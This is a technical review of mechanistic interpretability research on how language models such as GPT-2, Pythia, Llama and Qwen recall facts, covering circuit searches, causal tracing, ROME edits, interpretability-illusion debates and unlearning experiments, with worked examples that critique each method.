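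The choice of penalty affects the result. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning on GPT-2 with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words had 499 edges on average and preferred the right name about 97% of the time. Circuits that only had to prefer the right name averaged 320 edges and did so about 99% of the time, but the search did not require them to reproduce the rest of the model's output.

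### Circuits for facts in GPT-2 medium

Yao and colleagues took their facts from the dataset used for the linear maps. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, using facts for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten. They cut edges by setting them to zero and then tested each circuit alone on other facts of the same kind. They call this a test of completeness, but in the terms used here it is a test of sufficiency.

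The table shows how often the right answer was in the top ten for seven of the 14 relations reported for GPT-2 medium. On the facts used for the search, the full model scored 100% for all seven.

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, search facts | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Person's native language | 92 | 76% | 50% | 76% |
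| Landmark's country | 278 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Country's capital | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 276 | 57% | 7% | 57% |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 226 | 66% | 100% | 66% |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 433 | 20% | 93% | 13% |

Across all 14 relations, the circuits averaged 73% on the search facts, compared with 98% for the full model. Yao and colleagues describe this as over 70% of the performance with less than 10% of the graph. The largest circuit has 573 edges, which is less than 1% of the graph by the count above. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the new facts, which shows that the choice of edges matters, though random circuits are an easy baseline to beat.

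On new facts, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%. The circuit did better for five relations, worse for four and equally well for five. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components lowers the full model's score. Their search would also produce such gains if the edges that suppress the right answer on the search facts suppress it on new ones too. Either way, a circuit that is right where the model is wrong matches it poorly. On at least 59% of the new facts about countries' languages, the circuit and the model must disagree about whether the right answer belongs in the top ten.

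The top-ten measure is also easy to satisfy when a relation has few likely answers. When Yao and colleagues ablated a head that carries information about France, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely. So a circuit that did not use the country and ranked ten common languages first could still score well. Capitals are a harder test because there are many more of them, and the circuit succeeded on all the search facts but none of the new ones.

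But the full model also scored 0% on the new capitals, even though another table in the same paper shows GPT-2 medium ranking the correct answer in its top ten for all 24 capitals and all 24 languages in the dataset. Either the two tests used different facts or prompts, or one of the tables is wrong. Until someone resolves this, the comparisons on the search facts are the safer evidence.

Yao and colleagues also followed single facts through a circuit by converting intermediate outputs into words. For "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 attends to the relation and outputs words such as "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France" and already has "French" in its output. MLP 17 receives both outputs, and after this layer "French" is the most likely word at the last position. Later heads raise its probability further. "France" stays improbable at that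 position. Yao and colleagues therefore favour Geva and colleagues' account, in which heads read out the answer, over that of Lv and colleagues, in which heads pass the country's name to a later MLP.

Converted outputs show what a component writes but don't prove that the answer depends on it. The researchers tested this dependence in the full model for some heads that join the circuit when the prompt includes a solved example. Ablating these heads lowered the model's score on people's occupations from 35 to 23, while ablating random heads lowered it to 32. For comparative adjectives, the score fell from 62 to 33, compared with 58 when random heads were ablated.

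### Weights whose removal suppresses a fact

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched for parts that are necessary. They trained masks on the individual weights of four GPT-2 models, using the same kind of random switch as DiscoGP. Removing the masked weights had to bring the model's predictions for a chosen set of facts as close as possible to random guessing, while leaving its predictions for other facts and for Wikipedia text unchanged. The mask also had to be small. Each set contained 11 to 40 simple facts, such as "A chart is a map" or "A fruit can be eaten".

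In GPT-2 small, the masks for seven sets of facts from WordNet, a lexical database, covered 1.4% of the eligible weights, all in the upper half of the model. Removing the masked weights raised the average perplexity on the chosen facts from 162 to 753. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability of the right word, so higher is worse. Removing the same number of random weights raised perplexity on those facts by only 24. Removing the masked weights hardly changed perplexity on other facts, and raised it on ordinary text by 0.5 from about 38. The method also worked in the larger GPT-2 models.

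But a perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.6%, and the right word ranked about 45th on average before the removal. In many cases, the model wouldn't have given the answer even then. Yao and colleagues use a much stricter standard, requiring the answer to rank in the top ten. The masks show that a few weights can strongly affect these probabilities, but this is weaker evidence about how a model recalls a fact it can state.

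Bayazit and colleagues also tested 20 phrasings not used in training. For the three sets of facts they tried, perplexity rose by 492 to 916. They conclude that the suppression carries over to new wording, but the rise is only about 15% to 30%, because GPT-2 small already had an average perplexity of 3,231 on the less favourable phrasings. On the original phrasings, perplexity at least doubled for the same three sets.

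Masking whole neurons instead of weights damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did. This suggests that the neurons also take part in recalling unrelated facts. The weight masks were also incomplete. Removing the union of three masks trained from different random starting points raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask, although it also did more damage elsewhere.

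To see whether GPT-2 small could recover, the researchers removed weights tied to 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and then fine-tuned the model. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on these questions was 14 percentage points lower than without the removal, and barely better than guessing. When they trained all the weights, the gap was less than 4 points.

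A component can pass a necessity test without supplying the fact. Suppose component P adds 5 to an answer's score, Q subtracts 5, and R adds 3. Removing P lowers the score from 3 to −2, so P appears necessary, even though P and Q cancel out and R accounts for the whole score. A search for components whose removal lowers the score could easily select P.

Sufficiency has a similar weakness. Bayazit and colleagues trained another mask so that the part it kept would express the facts. The resulting subnetwork was very small, and removing it from the model suppressed the facts but also damaged unrelated ones. When they combined this aim with their original one, the subnetwork grew by about 4% of the weights. They suggest that training a mask only to express facts can select weights that compute the right answer in isolation but aren't responsible for it in the full model. The same could happen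 with any method that trains a mask, though DiscoGP guards against it by penalising right answers from the rest of the model.

### What fills the rest of the model

Yao and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, whereas ACDC and Edge Pruning often replace it with values from other prompts or with averages. A circuit that works with these replacement values may fail when those values are set to zero.

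Take the Jordan prompt again, with a logit difference of 6 between "basketball" and "baseball" and these invented contributions:

- Head A reads the name and adds 2.
- MLP B adds 3, but only if it receives both A's output and a signal from relation head R that the question is about a sport.
- Other components add 1, but their average contribution over many athletes is 0.

Suppose the circuit contains A and B but not R. If we replace everything outside the circuit with its average over athlete prompts, R still sends its signal, because every prompt is about an athlete's sport. The circuit then reaches 2 + 3 = 5, or 83% of the full difference. If we instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, R's signal disappears, so B adds nothing and the circuit reaches 2, or 33%.

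The patched test is acceptable if the question is only how the model distinguishes Jordan from Ruth, but a circuit meant to explain recall fully should include R.

DiscoGP sets inactive edges to zero while it trains the mask, so the circuit, which its developers call a sheaf, has to work without them. In Chen and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, sheaves for the Mary-and-John sentences kept 987 edges on average, about 3% of the total, and preferred the right name almost 100% of the time. The edges outside the sheaves did so 46% of the time, which is about chance. The other tasks concern grammar and code documentation, so they don't show how well DiscoGP isolates factual recall.

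ACDC also finds larger circuits with zeros than with patched values. At the same threshold, its circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences averaged 2,195 edges with zeros and 353 with patched values, at accuracies of 88% and 91%. Some of the additional edges may carry shared information like R's signal. Others may only keep the residual stream close to its normal values, because the model never ran with most of its inputs set to zero in training. The edge counts don't show which edges play which role.

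### One circuit, several scores

The inserted value is one of six choices that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies. Researchers also decide how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths; which token positions to use; whether to damage a good run or repair a bad one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices. These choices affect the scores of circuits including the athlete circuit in Pythia.

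The unit of ablation can matter as much as the value. Suppose the researchers describe the invented circuit as A and B, each receiving the name and writing to the output, but overlook the edge from A to B. They use averages in both of these tests:

| What they ablate | What B receives from A | Logit difference | Share of the full model's 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components except A and B | its output on the Jordan prompt | 2 + 3 = 5 | 83% |
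| All edges outside the circuit | its average output | 2 + 0 = 2 | 33% |

The first test credits the circuit with the effect of an edge it doesn't include. Wang and colleagues specified the edges of the best-known circuit, which has 26 heads in GPT-2 small, but they tested it by ablating whole components. Their figure of 87% therefore doesn't show that those edges are enough.

Mean ablation also requires researchers to choose which prompts to average over. If most of them are about basketball players, the average activations favour "basketball", so the ablated components still help the circuit produce that answer.

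Researchers also have to combine the scores for different prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 5 and 1.5. The circuit's shares of the full model's logit difference are 83% and 300%, which average 192%. If we average the logit differences first, both come to 3.25 and the score is 100%, even though the circuit is off by 1 on each prompt. Reporting the error on each prompt as well as the score would reveal this.

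### Larger models and changes during training

Recalling a fact seems to involve more of a model than copying an answer from a text. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, compared the two in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt combined a factual question with a short passage. To make the models copy, they replaced the answer in the passage with a plausible alternative, such as New York instead of Seattle. To make the models use their memory, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash.

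They then inserted values from a corrupted prompt into more and more components until the model stopped giving its answer. About ten heads were enough when the model copied its answer, but it took more than 30 when the model recalled the answer from memory. MLP layers also mattered more for recall, and the most important components in the two cases hardly overlapped.

This tests what breaks recall, so it doesn't show that the 30 heads could produce the answer alone. Backup components may be one reason so many have to fail. Yao and colleagues found that the circuits in GPT-2 medium were spread over many layers. In TinyLlama, a newer model, the heads with recognisable roles were more concentrated.

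Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, examined how factual circuits develop. They used 160 facts in ten relations and compared 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B with the finished model. They traced each predicted word back through the model and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. Because this method doesn't ablate components, self-repair can't distort its results, but the method also can't establish that a connection is necessary.

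The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. Most of the early ones contributed to words of all kinds. Heads that contributed only to the answers to particular facts increased from 11 to 99 and were the least stable. The overlap in this group between the last snapshot and the finished model was 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. A lot of training separates the two, from 838 billion tokens to about 2.7 trillion, although Hakimi and colleagues describe the snapshot as the one just before the final model. The MLP layers changed less.

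In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues studied circuits while models continued training on new material. They report that what a model already knows influences how it acquires new facts.

OLMo-7B first reached 80% accuracy on questions about places and similar categories after training on 104 billion tokens, and on questions about people's names after 293 billion. Many of the answer-specific heads changed after that. Some of this turnover may come from heads close to the threshold, which can enter or leave a circuit after a tiny change. If the rest is real, the model kept giving many of the same answers while different heads contributed to them, so a circuit extracted from one snapshot may not describe the next.

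## Editing and unlearning as tests of where a fact is stored

A circuit search tests part of a model by running it alone or removing it. Another test is to change the weights, which researchers call model editing, or unlearning if they want to remove a fact. If one layer holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, rewriting that layer should let us change the model's answer to Paris. The model should give the new answer wherever it uses the fact, including in rephrased questions, and should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

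### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for a place to edit. They studied GPT-2 XL, using a form of denoising that they call causal tracing. It needs three runs of the model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they are:

- **Clean run:** The model receives the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal values.
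- **Corrupted run:** They add random noise to the embeddings of the name, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
- **Restored run:** They add the noise again but copy one saved value back in, such as an MLP layer's output at the last token of the name.

The effect of that value is

P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

For a similar prompt in GPT-J, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one value raised the corrupted run's probability to a hypothetical 40%, the effect would be 39.9 percentage points, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise.

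Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. So a clean vector from a low layer helps only if the MLPs above can process it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead didn't produce this pattern. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject, and conjectured that any of these layers could store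 any fact equally well.

### The rank-one edit

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. They treat W as a memory in which the activations at the end of a name are a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it.

For the key of the Space Needle, k\*, they average the activations over short random texts that end with the name. They then use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A second objective keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" the same, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. The new matrix is

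W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row. For the key k\*, the output becomes exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C helps keep this fraction small for other subjects. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is active for most names, with an average squared activation of 4, and the second is rarely active, with an average of 0.25. The Space Needle's key is (2, 1) and another landmark's is (2, 0). Without C, the other landmark would receive 4/5 of the change, because the two keys share the first neuron. With C, C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 4), and the fraction falls to 1/5.

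Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test such edits on false statements. After 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the true one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures. In one example, they used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then generated text saying that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, still gave his field as astronomy, as it had before the edit.

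ROME generalised best when the researchers edited at the last token of the name, around layer 18, near the layer where the tracing effect peaked. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

However, the edits didn't change every use of a fact. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model still gives the same answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues infer that the model stores the two directions of the fact separately. That would explain the result, but if every failure to generalise is taken as a sign of a separate fact, no failure could count against the claim that the edit was made where the original fact is stored.

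### Tracing and editing disagree

The match between tracing and editing was a match between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knows, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time, and edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

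where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a layer should work better for facts that trace to that layer. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although editing works well in layers 4 to 9.

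ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer the researchers tried except the last. Such small variation between facts can be only part of the reason the correlations are weak. The researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

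The relationship was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the right answer despite noise in the name, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% of the variance.

### Two readings of the mismatch

One interpretation is that tracing fails to locate where facts are stored. As with other denoising methods, a layer's restored output also depends on the layers below it, so the restored layer might only strengthen the answer "Seattle" after lower layers have already supplied it. Tracing would then show where the information is present, which may not be where the weights supply it.

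Hase and colleagues lean towards the other reading, that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. They still consider tracing informative about which representations carry a fact, but they think the best place to change the model's answer is a separate question. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues' conjecture has a similar consequence. If any middle layer could hold any fact, then successfully writing a fact into layer 6 is little evidence that layer 6 held the old one.

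Both readings could be right. A fact may also depend on several layers at once, in which case neither method could find a single location.

The way ROME chooses v\* supports the second reading. ROME uses gradient descent to find any output of the edited layer that makes the whole model answer "Paris", with the other layers unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 16 to 20 add 6 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 6 adds nothing. If v\* makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Paris", the model answers "Paris", but the edit has only overridden the fact, because the weights that supply "Seattle" are unchanged. If layer 6 had supplied "Seattle" itself, the same procedure would have replaced the fact, and the rewrite score would be high in both cases.

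ROME doesn't require an MLP layer, because any matrix can act as a memory in this sense. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer language model.

The added matrix can also reveal an edit afterwards. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the matrix's rank-one structure can help identify the edited layer, and how the edited weights can help identify the relation. This locates the edit, but the model may have stored the fact somewhere else beforehand.

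### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why a layer that doesn't hold a fact can still be easy to edit. They start with activation patching along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B replaces the activations b with

b + (v · a − v · b)v

where a stands for the activations on prompt A. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

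Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does the work. Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
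|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 2 · 2 + 1 = 5 |

The last patch looks as successful as the one on the third unit. It works because it carries the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the network's output, into the second unit, which is normally inactive. This creates a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

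MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so W maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations to zero. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seems to encode the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all the layer's neurons slightly increased the difference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 141%, 128% and 124% respectively.

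The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching activations from a prompt about the Colosseum along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

The connection with ROME is algebraic. An intervention that removes the activations x along a vector v, which may have any length, changes the layer's output by

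−(v · x)Wv

Adding the rank-one matrix −(Wv)vᵀ to W has the same effect. For a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could often find a v that closely approximated a given ROME edit. When they removed the part of v that W maps to zero, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

So an edit can use differences between subjects that the original W discards. For example, a layer's neurons may respond differently to "Space Needle" than to other names even if W never uses that difference. The edited matrix can use it to make the model output "Paris". The edit only requires a recognisable key for the Space Needle, which most layers above the first few probably have. This would explain why ROME works at almost every layer, but it doesn't show that any particular edit worked this way instead of replacing a stored fact.

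### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find these directions. They see the results as facts about how networks represent information. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid the directions a later matrix ignores.

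They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the part of the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion even though it produces the output.

This result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Scaling it up to length 1 gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. Rescaling doesn't make the test valid, though, because the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. The output of a single-output network depends on only one direction, so the toy example can't show whether the test works in a real MLP layer.

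Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the one the network uses to compute its output. They reply that, in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are different components.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are more practical. For the sentences about Mary and John, patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own runs gave nearly the same number. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect important because circuits often have several components that contribute to the same signal, and three this strong would together change the prediction.

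For factual recall, Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. The direction could simply mean "give the Colosseum's answer", and it would probably fail for other landmarks. This is a good reason not to treat it as the model's representation of location. The objection weakens the comparison with ROME less, since ROME also optimises each edit for one fact. If anything, it applies to ROME as well, because a vector optimised to produce one answer needn't resemble anything the model uses.

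### Unlearning athletes' sports

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reused the athlete dataset to test whether a better account of recall leads to better edits in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained probes on each layer and looked for a rapid rise in accuracy to find the layers that look up the sport. These were MLP layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, close to the layers in the athlete effective model of Pythia 2.8B.

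They then fine-tuned only these MLPs to change what the model says about chosen athletes while preserving other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they fine-tuned components selected by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of causal tracing. Other comparisons used random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model. The lookup layers, the traced components and the random components had equal numbers of trainable parameters.

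In one experiment, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer, first on the original prompt and then in a multiple-choice question with four sports:

| What they trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0% | 11% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| Components from attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
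| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| Components from causal tracing | 20% | 85% |

Editing the components found by attribution patching gave a perfect result on the original prompt, but the models could still use the fact in another format. We would expect this if the edit blocked one way of expressing the fact but left the fact itself in place.

A model that had simply lost the information would choose the right sport about 25% of the time. The models do so only 11% of the time, so they seem to have learned to avoid "basketball". They could do this without forgetting anything about individual athletes, because all the athletes whose sports they had to retain play something else.

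Editing selected athletes is a fairer test, because other athletes in the same sport must keep their sport. Guo and colleagues edited models to assign 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. All the methods did about equally well on the original prompt, but only edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful degree to the multiple-choice version, beating the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. Edits to lookup layers also did best on multiple-choice questions on CounterFact. But when the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally.

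They also tested whether the old facts would come back by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. After edits to traced components, as much as 63% of the lost accuracy returned, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But editing the whole model, all MLPs, random MLPs or random components gave results competitive with editing the lookup layers. The relearning test therefore counts against tracing as a guide to unlearning but gives little evidence that the lookup layers are special.

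Probe results were similar. Probes in early layers still recovered the original sport almost perfectly after edits to traced components, but they recovered it least often after edits to the lookup layers. Part of this difference was inevitable, since changing a late layer can't affect activations in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, some methods that didn't use a located mechanism did about as well as editing the lookup layers.

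Guo and colleagues take their results to support the first reading of the mismatch. They argue that output-based methods tend to select the components that extract a fact and put it into the required format, and miss the layers that look it up. Their evidence is stronger for attribution patching than for causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing did not favour extraction on these facts, selecting 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters.

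These results strengthen the case that early MLP layers supply the sport. They come closer to the original test than a high rewrite score does, because the changed fact appears in a different kind of question. But they don't rule out an override. If fine-tuning makes an early layer write "baseball" strongly enough to outweigh or cancel "basketball", every later component that reads the athlete's vector will receive the new sport. Such an edit would work in any format, whether or not the early layer had supplied the old sport. The random MLPs are only a partial control, because many of them come later in the model. Equally early components outside the lookup MLPs would be a better comparison.

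Attention is one candidate. Guo and colleagues found attention heads above layer 2 that affected how well probes could read the sport, unlike in Pythia. They left these heads out because earlier studies had attributed most of the lookup to MLPs. That choice may suit Qwen-based models less well because they seem to rely more on attention for facts.

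## Layer paths in Llama and Qwen: several sets of layers for one fact

Causal tracing and ROME target one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, at a time. If a model needs several layers in turn to recall a fact, neither method can find a single place for it. Hochman and colleagues therefore searched for a set of layers for each fact that is enough to produce the right answer but stops working if they leave out any one layer. They call this a minimal attribute-computation path. Another path for the same fact may be shorter, because "minimal" means only that the path has no spare layers.

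The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Each model was tested on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that have one-token answers and that the model completes correctly. The interventions changed only the residual stream at the tokens of the entity's name, and each layer's attention heads and MLP were treated as a single unit.

### Locking and isolating

Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first look for the earliest layer at which the name's vectors contain enough information for this answer. To test a layer, they copy its output at the name into every higher layer. They call this operation "lock", because the name's vectors then stay the same from that layer on. The model processes the other tokens as usual, so its attention heads have to get the answer from the frozen vectors. If they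 lock too early a layer, the model continues with a word like "The", and layer 9 is the first that gives "German".

They then look for the layers up to layer 9 that the model can't do without. This takes a second prompt with the same kind of entity, the same number of tokens and a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". An operation called "isolate" sends Merkel's vectors only through the layers on a candidate path and fills the gaps with vectors from the Gates prompt. If the path consists of layers 4 and 8, the layers receive these inputs at the name:

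| Layer | Input at the name |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Gates's vectors |
| 4 | Merkel's embeddings, which no layer has processed yet |
| 5 to 7 | Gates's vectors |
| 8 | The output of layer 4 |
| 9 and above | The output of the layer below, as usual |

Attention heads at "is" can read from the name's position at every layer, and in the skipped layers that position holds Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process or read Merkel's vectors in those layers.

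The search is greedy, always taking the longest jump that preserves the right answer. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. Each jump has to pass two tests, one with the higher layers running normally and one with the output of layer 9 locked into all of them. The search ends at layer 9, or earlier if locking the latest output already gives "German".

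Because the search takes the longest jump that works, no layer can be removed from the path. Leaving out layer 4 would require a jump from the embeddings to layer 8, which has already failed. But the path may not be the shortest. Suppose a jump to layer 3 would also work, and layer 9 can be reached from layer 3 but not from layer 4. The search would still choose layer 4 and might end up with layers 4, 8 and 9, although 3 and 9 would have been enough.

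### Primary paths

Hochman and colleagues call the paths found by this search "primary paths". On average, the name's vectors were sufficient after layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen, counting from zero, although for some facts they were not sufficient until layer 15 or 20. These averages are close to layer 6, where the athlete study's effective model of Pythia 2.8B ended.

Early endpoints also fit previous work on very different prompts. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B ten maths problems and skipped one layer at a time at the earlier tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

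Primary paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embeddings as a step. (Qwen's average endpoint is also 7.97.) Only 33.1% of Llama's paths skipped a layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better than Llama. The gaps were small. The average path skipped 0.7 of the roughly 5.6 layers up to its endpoint in Llama and 2.0 of about 9 in Qwen.

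The researchers conclude that a single fact is distributed over the weights of several layers. That is possible, but a path with several layers doesn't establish it. As they acknowledge, a layer on the path may extract part of the answer, prepare the vector for extraction, or convert what an earlier layer extracted into a usable form. Early layers may also be necessary because they combine "Angela" with "Merkel". The path could therefore have five layers even if one layer stored the whole fact.

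Path length varied with the kind of fact, but which kinds had longer paths differed between the two models, and between primary paths and the alternative ones described below. In some cases, the models needed fewer layers for an entity's continent than for a company's headquarters, as we might expect if more specific facts take more processing.

The team also tested whether the model first identifies the entity and then retrieves the attribute. They inserted vectors from the path into another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote the entity's full name. It did so at some step for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They infer that a model can often recall an attribute without explicitly representing the entity's identity, though it may represent the identity in a form that this prompt doesn't reveal.

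Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, give some reason to think so. For each of 200 well-known entities, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name in different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. They then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated one entity's neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

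A single neuron can therefore be enough to trigger recall. This is compatible with paths of several layers, because all the later layers still run after the neuron fires. For example, the neuron might identify Barack Obama, and later layers might supply his spouse's name. However, the effects were weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the models that Hochman and colleagues studied.

### Alternative and hybrid paths

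To look for other paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without its upper limit, so that a path could continue beyond the earliest sufficient layer. They found a path that differed from the primary one for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These are the averages:

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
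| Steps, with the embeddings | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

(For Qwen's alternative paths, the first two rows imply 9.6 skipped layers, not 10.4.)

Two paths count as different even if they differ by a single layer. But most of the alternative paths are longer and end deeper than the primary ones, and they use the model's middle layers much more. This redundancy concerns how the model processes the name itself, whereas earlier studies found self-repair at the last position of the prompt.

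The search design explains some of the contrast. A primary path can't extend past the earliest sufficient layer, so it can't contain more than five or six layers in the average Llama case. An alternative path has no such limit, and the search always selects the longest available jump, so it could miss a second path within the early layers and report one that makes a long detour.

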